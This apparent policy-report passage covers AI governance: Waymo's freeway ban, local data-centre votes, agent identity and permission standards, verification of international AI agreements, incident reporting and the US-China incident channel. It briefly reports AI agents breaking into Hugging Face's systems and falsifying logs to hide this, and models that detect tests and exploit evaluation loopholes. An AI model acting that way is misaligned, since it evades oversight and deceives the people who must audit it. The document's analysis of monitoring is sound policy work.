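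Waymo cars have shut down in San Francisco during a power cut and disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the state counted 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles from January to mid-November 2026. San Francisco (267) and Los Angeles (195) had 81% of these crashes, though neither city licenses the cars.

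Waymo was involved in 536 of the crashes, but it also runs by far the largest fleet, and the count does not show who was at fault. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile has been falling. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A city could therefore have more blocked junctions but fewer injured people, and officials who mostly hear about the blockages might ban cars that make their streets safer.

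City vetoes would also disrupt travel between cities. A ride from San Francisco to its airport passes through several other cities, and any one of them could close the route. The state could keep the power to license the cars but let cities impose limited conditions, such as keeping cars away from a fire or a street festival. Cities would then have less reason to demand a veto.

A state regulator can quickly restrict self-driving cars through a company's permit. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's DMV restricted Waymo's permit, banning its cars from freeways. It did not need a new law or proof that anyone had been hurt. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction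 zones and emergency vehicles.

The DMV had reason to be strict because an earlier remedy had failed. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It then changed its software and returned to the freeways. Such mistakes are shared errors of the kind discussed earlier, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software and can misread the same cones.

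The ban also led Waymo to pause freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Arizona, Florida and Texas gained a safety review without paying for one, but their residents lost a service because of a decision by another state's regulator and Waymo's response to it. This is a milder version of how EU rules can spread abroad.

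Congress could give the federal government more of this authority. Federal law already forbids states from setting their own standards for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. In 2017, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have extended that ban to the design and performance of automated driving systems. The Senate never passed it, and lawmakers have since introduced new versions. Such a law would spare manufacturers from having to build different cars for different states. But if it also stopped states from restricting a company's permit because of how its cars drive, riders and road workers would have to wait for a federal recall.

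### Towns that vote against data centres

The federal government wants companies to build data centres quickly, but towns and counties usually decide how land is used. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites a consultancy that counted at least 45 measures, nearly all of which had passed or were about to.

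The measures varied widely. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least six places voted to ban construction outright. In Kansas, one measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Its voters rejected a requirement for independent technical review and public hearings on large projects by 325 votes to 105 (Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have applied to the data centre Applied Digital was already building there, but a councillor feared that the company would respond by trying to remove its site from the town, which would have reduced Harwood's tax revenue. The vote may therefore reflect concern about losing that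 revenue as much as support for data centres.

Towns with a measure on the ballot are likely to have organised opponents, so the results may not represent the country. But polls also show opposition. In a September Quinnipiac University survey, 72% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Local governments can approve projects that do more harm than good overall, or reject projects that would be beneficial overall. Suppose a data centre would pay a town 8 million a year in taxes and cost its residents 3 million in noise and traffic, but raise electricity bills elsewhere in the region by 10 million. The town gains 5 million by approving it, while the region as a whole loses 5 million. Now suppose the centre would cause the same noise and traffic but pay only 2 million in taxes, leave electricity bills unchanged, and be worth 20 million after tax to its owner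 and customers around the country. The town refuses because it would lose 1 million, although the country would gain 19 million.

Neither case requires Washington to overrule the town. In the first case, a data centre that had to pay for the extra electricity costs would go ahead only if it was worth the full cost. In the second, its owner could pay the town another 2 million a year, and both would gain. The No Harm Data Centers Act, a House bill from April, would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Payments to towns are harder to arrange if residents do not trust the company. In Harwood, construction began less than a month after residents found out about the project.

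So far, the administration has not tried to take away zoning powers. The December 2025 order and the March framework both leave the siting of data centres to states, although the framework would speed up federal permits. A Senate bill takes a similar approach. It would change federal permitting and direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the costs that data centres impose on the grid. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it.

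If a town refuses a data centre, the developer may build it in the next town, much as Fremont's turn bans sent cars into another neighbourhood. Total construction will fall only if many places with enough land and power refuse. A few dozen local votes are too few to show that this is happening, but state action could have a larger effect. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium until the state has more thorough rules.

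### One law and many enforcers in the European Union

The EU has a common AI law but leaves much of the enforcement to its 27 member states. National authorities oversee most AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. A company therefore has the same duties throughout the EU, but its chance of being inspected may vary widely between countries.

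EU countries share the same data protection law but can enforce it differently. In spring 2023, Italy's regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks, and no other member state did the same. In most cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where a company has its European headquarters takes the lead. Many large technology firms chose Ireland, and critics have long accused its regulator of acting too slowly.

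The AI Act has a procedure for such disagreements. If a national authority restricts a dangerous AI system, it must notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified and the other member states must take appropriate measures too. If someone objects, the Commission decides. One strict authority can protect people throughout the EU this way, but the procedure does not help if no authority examines the system.

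That was a real possibility in 2026, because some countries were late in setting up their authorities. The AI Office, which gained more cases under the Digital Omnibus, can treat companies more evenly, but it is further from the hospitals and employers that use the companies' systems.

### Local promotion and central warnings in China

China's central government can overrule any local government, but the two have still sent mixed signals about AI agents. In early 2026, several local governments offered support to businesses that built on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, while central bodies warned about its security risks.

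Local officials have good reason to promote AI agents because new companies bring jobs and tax revenue to their district, while the victims of a data leak or a hijacked agent may live anywhere in the country. The town that approves a data centre at its region's expense creates the same externality. Competition for companies can strengthen the incentive to promote agents, as it can between countries.

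The central government has also encouraged the behaviour it warns about. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Beijing could forbid local subsidies for risky agents, but that would make its target harder to meet.

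## Shared standards for AI agents

A national government can overrule its states and cities, but no government has authority over everyone involved when an AI agent makes a mistake in a purchase that spans several countries. Shared standards could help the parties find out what happened and who should pay.

Suppose Ana, who lives in Portugal, asks an AI agent to buy a particular camera for at most €500. An American company built the agent, which runs on servers in Singapore. The agent finds the camera for €480 at a shop in Japan and passes the order to another company's checkout agent. The shop's confirmation page fails to load, so the checkout agent orders again, and Ana receives two cameras and a bill for €960.

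Each order cost less than €500, so neither looked wrong on its own. The table shows what the parties need to know at each step.

| Step | What someone needs to know | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives the agent the task | Who she is and what she allows | A login and a detailed permission |
| The agent contacts the shop | Which company runs it | A digital signature on each request |
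| The agent passes on the order | How much authority it hands over | A narrower permission |
| The shop accepts the order | Whether the permission covers it | A payment protocol |
| Ana complains | What each agent did, and when | Records that nobody can secretly change |
| Someone refunds Ana | Who is responsible | Contracts, card rules and law |

Technical standards can help with every step except deciding who is responsible. None covers the whole process, according to *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review.

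### Proving who sent an agent

People commonly share their own passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If Ana does this, the shop cannot tell her agent from her, and she will struggle to show that she did not place the second order herself.

A digital signature avoids this. The company that runs the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It signs each request with the secret key, and the shop uses the public key to check the signature. This proves which company's agent is visiting, but not which of its users sent it or what that user allowed.

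*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three additions. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. Certification provides claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID identifies one user's running copy of the agent and can carry the information from the other two. Separate IDs are useful because two people can give the same product very different instructions.

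Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's licence plate. Other drivers can see the number but need the registry to find the owner. Similarly, the shop could see that someone is responsible for the agent without learning Ana's name, which a trusted intermediary could reveal if a dispute arose.

A certificate's reliability depends on the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites but often failed to make the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that TRUSTe-certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dubious websites may have had the most to gain from buying a certificate.

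### Proving what the agent may do

OAuth 2.0, a standard that many websites already use, lets a user give an agent limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in and approves a permission, and the service issues a token, a piece of data that the agent presents when it acts. The token can expire after an hour, and the user can cancel it at any time.

Many tokens still allow more than the task requires, or work for anyone who steals them. NIST describes extensions that address both problems. One makes the agent prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions. Ana's permission could cover one purchase of one camera for at most €500 before Friday. The payment company would then refuse the second order, provided it tracked whether the permission had been used. If Ana had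 allowed any purchases of up to €500, both orders would go through.

The agent could also ask Ana to approve every step, but NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the agent proceed with routine steps and ask for confirmation when the stakes or the uncertainty are high.

None of this helps if an agent uses Ana's browser and does not identify itself. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, therefore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation and a way to undo the result. The Japanese shop could ask any customer who orders the same camera twice in two minutes whether the second order is intentional. This would catch many mistakes by both people and agents, and the shop would not have to wait for an international agreement.

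### Passing limits down a chain

Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. An agent that compares prices needs the name of the camera Ana wants but not her card details, and without those details, criminals who hijack the agent cannot spend her money.

Several narrow permissions can together exceed a user's limit. If Ana's agent gives three checkout agents a limit of €500 each, none can exceed her limit alone, but together they can spend €1,500. To prevent this, her agent has to divide the budget or give all three a shared permission that works only once. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, would carry information about the original permission from agent to agent, so that each agent's authority can shrink as the task is passed on.

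Ana's agent usually cannot watch what a checkout agent's subcontractors do. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agent it hired and sign a report. Ana's agent would then verify the signatures and assess whether the checkout agent is competent to judge others' work. A valid signature does not prove that the work was good, and a careless report can still mislead everyone further up the chain.

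Reports are more useful in a dispute if nobody can rewrite them afterwards. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry changes every later code, so anyone who saved the latest code before the change can detect it. *Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026), an Internet-Draft that has not become a standard, proposes a log of this kind that would expose changes even by the agent's own operator. Such a log could show that the checkout agent placed two orders, but it could not prove that the agent had recorded everything it did.

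*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that goes further by proving who operates an agent and that nobody has replaced its code. Rivals could use this to check that an agent's instructions had not changed, which is part of what strategic delegation requires, but it would not make a language model's behaviour predictable.

### Who pays for the second camera

Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, each party would claim from the one it has a contract with. Ana would claim from the American company, which would then claim from the checkout company, so she would not have to pursue a business she had never heard of. Software cannot own money or be sued, so the companies behind the agents have to accept responsibility for these claims.

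The chain breaks if one of the companies is bankrupt or its contract excludes such claims. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where either an agent's operator must take responsibility for everything further down, or the agent must stop and ask the person for new authority. Taking responsibility can be cheap for small purchases. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and costs €300 to put right, the operator can cover all such mistakes for €0.30 per purchase, whereas suing across borders over €480 would cost Ana far more than the camera.

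If careful checks cost extra, people with little money may end up with less reliable agents. Tomašev and colleagues want a minimum level of reliability for every user, and mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions, so that competing agents cannot skip them to save time or money.

Undoing the purchase may be easier than deciding who was at fault. EU consumers can return most goods they buy online within 14 days, so Ana may lose only the postage if that right applies to the Japanese shop. Chan and colleagues point out that easy reversals make it harder for shops to predict demand and give users and developers less reason to prevent mistakes. Making users pay part of the cost of a reversal would preserve some of that incentive.

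Lawmakers have made few rules specifically for AI agents. *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous ones. Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies, but how it applies may be unclear when the customer authorised one purchase and the software made two. The EU's new product liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses like Ana's.

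Private rules may settle the question first. According to TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, an industry newsletter, Visa's new rules hold cardholders as responsible for payments their agents start as for payments they start themselves. This gives the shop certainty, but Ana bears the loss first, and she is least able to find out why the agent failed. If the agent's operator had to pay, it would have a stronger reason to prevent duplicate orders.

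### Who writes the standards

| Body | What its work covers | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (United States) | Agents' identity and authority | Ten principles published, practice guide to follow |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Signatures from automated visitors to websites | General signature standard finished, rules for bots in progress |
| FIDO Alliance (industry) | Credentials that link agents to consumers | Early work |
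| ISO and IEC (international) | How organisations manage AI | ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 |
| CEN and CENELEC (Europe) | How AI systems can comply with the EU AI Act | Behind schedule |
| Singapore | How organisations should govern agents | Voluntary framework, published in January 2026 |
| AI and payment companies | Tools, messages and payments | Protocols in use, some of them rivals |

In February, NIST asked for comments in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and received more than 600 responses. In October, it published its principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its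 access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. It should also be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully meet every principle.

Governance standards address different problems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but a shop cannot use it to check whether Ana authorised a purchase. The European standards cover areas such as risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, which would not normally include a shopping agent. Singapore's framework addresses agents directly. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers in advance and make people accountable for it, but compliance is voluntary.

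Companies have moved faster on the protocols agents need to do their work. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools such as calendars and databases. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages between agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed a different protocol for purchases. An agent that supports only one of the two payment protocols may be unable to buy from a shop that supports only the other.

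Gaps in standards may be a bigger problem than rivalry between the bodies that set them. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. For example, one IETF group works on letting publishers state how AI may use their content, while another works on verifying which bot is visiting a site. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that the identity systems that agents rely on are still maturing.

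### What developers have adopted

The best evidence on adoption is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined public documents on 30 leading agents up to the end of 2025.

| Feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports MCP for tools | 20 |
| Publishes stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Supports A2A for messages | 6 |
| Explicitly imitates ordinary browser traffic | 6 |
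| Signs its web requests | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. They did not test the products, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may do more than their documentation shows. The figures are also almost a year old, so more agents may sign their requests now.

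Developers gain directly from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) because it lets their agents use more tools. Having agents identify themselves mostly benefits websites and other users, and developers can lose business if websites block the agents they recognise. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works just like a human assistant when it fetches content for a user.

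Developers deciding whether to identify their agents to shops can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agents complete 80% of purchases if all developers identify them, but 60% if all hide them, because shops then make every customer pass extra checks. If one developer hides its agents while others identify theirs, its agents complete 90%. If it identifies its agents while others hide theirs, they complete 50%. Publishing a technical standard would not change the incentive to hide agents, but shops could change it by giving identified agents a faster checkout or higher limits. The separate channels for agents that Chan and colleagues propose could work this way.

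### Why agreement is hard

Developers may each favour the standard they have already built for, like the two countries in the earlier coordination game. A dominant company can also gain by refusing to recognise rivals' agent IDs. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant being unable to transfer its profile from Yelp to Google.

Early choices of protocol are hard to reverse. Suppose 1,000 businesses use an old protocol, and each business one can reach through it is worth 1. A safer protocol raises that value to 1.5. If 300 businesses have switched, the next to switch gains 450 but loses 700 because it can no longer reach the businesses still on the old protocol. Switching is worthwhile only once more than 400 have switched. A business may adopt the safer protocol earlier if it can also keep the old one. When 300 have switched, supporting both is worthwhile if the extra cost is below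 450. Governments could also start the change by requiring the safer protocol for their own purchases.

The internet has had this problem with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks but doesn't verify the routes they announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site offline worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

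Large firms can bring enough users to a standard that others want to join. Google, for example, worked with many large companies when it introduced A2A. But smaller developers with better designs may fail to attract enough users, and the firms whose standards are adopted can write rules that suit their business. A company that sells advertising might prefer a protocol that makes it hard for agents to block adverts. Anthropic and Google have since handed MCP and A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. This reduces each company's control over its protocol, although firms that can pay engineers to take part still have more influence.

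Governments compete over standards too. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a US programme begun in February promotes industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. Other countries may benefit from the resulting standards but still worry that they favour American products.

### Accepting other countries' checks

Countries can cooperate without adopting identical rules. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's checks. Portugal could let an American auditor certify that Ana's agent meets EU rules, which would save the developer a second audit. It could instead accept American rules as good enough, which would save the developer more work but give Portugal less control. If one country's auditors are lenient, developers may go there for a certificate that other countries will accept.

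Agreements between pairs of countries also multiply quickly. Fifty countries would need 1,225 to cover every pair, whereas a shared body could assess each country once.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed such a body in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met agreed international standards, and each jurisdiction would still supervise its own companies. Members would refuse imports of products that used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to export AI chips to it. The proposal draws on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well countries oversee air safety.

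Trager and colleagues focused mainly on risks from advanced AI, but a similar body could set minimum standards for agents. For example, it could check whether the United States makes operators keep records and respond to foreign customers, and whether Singapore lets investigators obtain records from servers there. Ana would still have to make a claim, but she would have a regulator to turn to in each country.

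The threat of exclusion works best on countries that need access to members' markets or chips. It is much less credible against the United States, which produces most of the world's notable AI models, because members would lose many of the products they rely on. A certificate also covers a whole country, so careless companies in a certified country could gain access while careful companies elsewhere are excluded. Poorer countries might fail because they cannot afford a capable regulator, so they would need money and training as well as deadlines.

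### Privacy and fixing the rules too early

A permanent agent ID could help Ana get a refund, but it could also make it easy to track people. If shops, clinics and political groups all recorded the same ID for her agent, anyone who combined their records could learn a great deal about her. An authoritarian government could use such records to find its critics. Chan and colleagues also warn that criminals could use leaked records to pick valuable targets, and that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers.

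Using a different ID for each service would make such tracking harder. Some systems could also prove that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming that person. An intermediary that holds the names would still be a target for hackers and governments, so the rules on who can demand a name matter as much as the technology. Many tasks, such as looking up train times, may need no identity at all, but a bank has reason to know whose agent is asking for a loan.

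Setting detailed rules now could also make a poor design hard to replace, because agents are changing quickly and existing standards still have known gaps. Governments could start with features likely to remain useful, such as expiry dates, cancellable permissions and receipts, and let developers try different ways of providing them. Waiting also has a drawback. Chan and colleagues think it may become harder to persuade developers to use a separate channel for agents, because agents have less need for one once they can use ordinary websites as well as people can.

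## Monitoring companies and countries

A shared standard for AI agents, a treaty or a promise to slow down does little good if companies or countries can break it unnoticed. Verification means checking that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. It needs to catch only enough breaches to make cheating not worth the risk.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose a party that cheats gains 100 if nobody finds out and loses 300 if somebody does. With a 10% chance of detection, cheating earns 60 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300). At 25% the average falls to zero, and above that it pays to comply. The general rule is:

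detection chance needed = gain if undetected ÷ (gain if undetected + loss if detected)

| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 900 | 300 | 75% |
| 9,900 | 300 | 97% |

A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting dominance is close to the case in the last row of the table. Penalties that deter ordinary cheating hardly matter to it, so inspectors would have to catch almost every breach. They would also have to catch it early, because a state that already had such an AI might be able to ignore the penalty.

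Combining several weak methods can make a breach more likely to be caught. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of catching a breach, together they have a 27% chance, which is enough in the first example. But if all three start from the same list of data centres, they will all miss any centre that isn't on it.

Inspectors also have to avoid false accusations. Suppose one of 200 data centres is cheating, and an inspection catches a cheating centre 80% of the time but wrongly flags an honest one 2% of the time. Inspecting all 200 would produce, on average, about four false alarms and 0.8 real ones. Since about five out of six alarms would be false, an alarm should lead to a second check before anyone imposes a penalty.

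### Large training runs and small decisions

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. A run on 100,000 advanced chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines, and only a few companies make the chips.

Delegating a decision to AI leaves little trace, because a bank or an army can do it by changing a software setting. A log of human approvals is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the decisions. A loan officer who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A regulator could test the officer by inserting some plainly wrong recommendations and counting how many the officer rejects. No army would let a rival test its officers this way, so the American and Chinese understanding on military AI is very hard to verify.

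Logs may also be false if agents can change them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

### Chips, inspectors and informants

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on devices attached from outside, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates how soon some methods could be ready. The table combines the two studies and adds satellites, which countries have long used to monitor arms treaties.

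| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intercepted signals | Large data centres | In use for arms control |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with AI staff | What they are working on | Under 1 year |
| Devices attached to chips | What the chips are doing | Could fit existing chips, but some technical problems remain |
| Security features inside chips | The chips' activity in the most detail | Insecure chips may need replacing |
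| AI that checks confidential data | Whether a secret model meets a rule | 1 to 4 years |

The estimates assume that governments want these methods to work. The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI development, so nobody has yet tried the methods on one.

Inspectors can use chip sales records to estimate how large a secret project could be. If manufacturers report selling a million chips and inspectors can account for 970,000, a secret data centre could hold at most about 30,000, or fewer if some of the missing chips are broken.

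Inspectors can also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this to confirm that a developer trained a model to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help anyone violate a treaty. If a developer falsified 100 of the 10,000 pieces in a run's record, repeating a random 1% of the pieces would catch at least one false piece 63% of the time, and repeating 3% would do so 95% of the time. But this works only for runs the developer has declared.

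Whistleblowers can reveal undeclared projects. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 39%. If AI does most of the research and only 50 people know, the chance falls to 5%. Delegating research to AI therefore weakens one of the few methods that countries could start using quickly. Governments could make people more willing to report by guaranteeing asylum and providing channels that resist state surveillance, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes.

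A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add monitoring by intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. The treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with the United States and China, so each could draw its own conclusions. The draft also protects each side's satellites and other remote monitoring from interference, a provision borrowed from Cold War missile treaties. Members could demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member demanded one in that convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

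Secrecy and sovereignty are the main obstacles to monitoring. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its training processes or confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An inspector who copied the weights could give a rival the result of years of work. The army may also use the same data centre. An AI that read the secret data and reported only "pass" or "fail" would reduce this risk, but both countries would have to trust the AI and the computer it ran on. Counting chips and measuring power use reveal less, so countries may find it easier to start with these.

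### What developers must report

Governments have more power over companies in their own territory, and some now require frontier developers to report serious incidents.

| | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** (from January 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
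| **European Union** | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The size of the fine matters because a developer can lose customers by reporting an incident. Suppose customers would withdraw $10 million of business if they learned of an incident. A developer that hides it keeps this business unless someone finds out, in which case it loses the business and also pays the fine. With a fine of $1 million, hiding the incident is more profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 91%. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. If it expected the maximum fine, a 2% chance of detection would be enough to make reporting the better financial choice.

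Confidentiality can also encourage developers to report incidents. If the regulator keeps the report secret and preparing it costs $0.5 million, a 5% chance of detection is enough to make reporting worthwhile, even with a fine of $1 million, because a developer caught hiding the incident would also lose its customers. But other developers whose models have the same fault may not hear about it. As a compromise, California exempts the reports from public records requests and publishes anonymised summaries every year.

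### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer cannot report incidents it has not noticed, and it may judge its own incidents too leniently. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

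OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

This kind of access is valuable because pre-release tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, more often than before. Evaluators inside a company can also examine its day-to-day use of its models, including those it has not released.

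METR has less power and independence than a bank examiner, though. A bank examiner usually works for the government and can demand documents by law, and the bank cannot choose a different one. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The White House Accord requires outside auditors, but they have a similar weakness because each company hires its own.

Even when an evaluator is free to publish, redactions can prevent readers from checking its conclusion, as with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A regulator could read the complete version and settle disputes about what to remove. METR has still criticised its host, finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

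METR's presence at both companies makes comparisons easier, but anything METR overlooks at one company it may overlook at the other.

Public evaluators would be more independent but need funding. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Britain gave its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, £100 million over two years, less than the major AI companies spend in a week. They also cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. A 0.1% levy on that investment would raise $527 million a year, roughly eight times the institute's original yearly budget, and the companies could not choose their inspectors.

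### Institutes and panels

Governments cannot easily compare their findings if each tests models differently. An international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, tries to solve this problem. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In 2025, members jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, mainly to improve their test methods. Such exercises help countries agree on how to interpret test results, but the network cannot force a developer to submit a model.

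The United Nations has a wider membership, and in 2025 its General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research without telling governments what to do. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new organisations, describes two criticisms of this model. Nearly two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the climate panel, and climate researchers have plenty of data, whereas companies keep much of the data on AI private. Evaluators with access to those companies could make the UN panel more useful if they were free to share what they found.

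### The American and Chinese incident channel

The first official dialogue on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years passed without another official dialogue.

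In September 2026, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up a new dialogue. They had held a first session before China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments said they would create a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November.

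Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, a quick call could explain what had happened and how to stop it. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA what the channel would need to work:

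1. Each country requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents to the government.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
3. Each has technical staff who can handle the reports.
4. Both protect the sensitive information they exchange.

The second step is difficult because a low threshold would produce too many warnings and a high one could miss the start of a crisis. A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so the other side would need evidence as well as a phone call. The two countries cannot use the channel to verify limits on AI development because they have not agreed on any.

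The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* notes that the absence of private companies from the talks also raises doubts about the alert system. A developer will often learn of an escaped agent before its government does.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing good practice in testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Abiri (2026), in the Chinese outlet Caixin, likewise suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place.

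Regular meetings would make such gaps less common. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue like the one the two countries' armed forces hold on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

A broader bargain could offer China more advanced chips in return for stronger safety commitments. This would give China a reason to accept inspections, but the Carnegie Endowment recommends that the United States reject any such deal. The United States could not easily take the chips back if China broke its promises.

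### Britain's plan for a global pact

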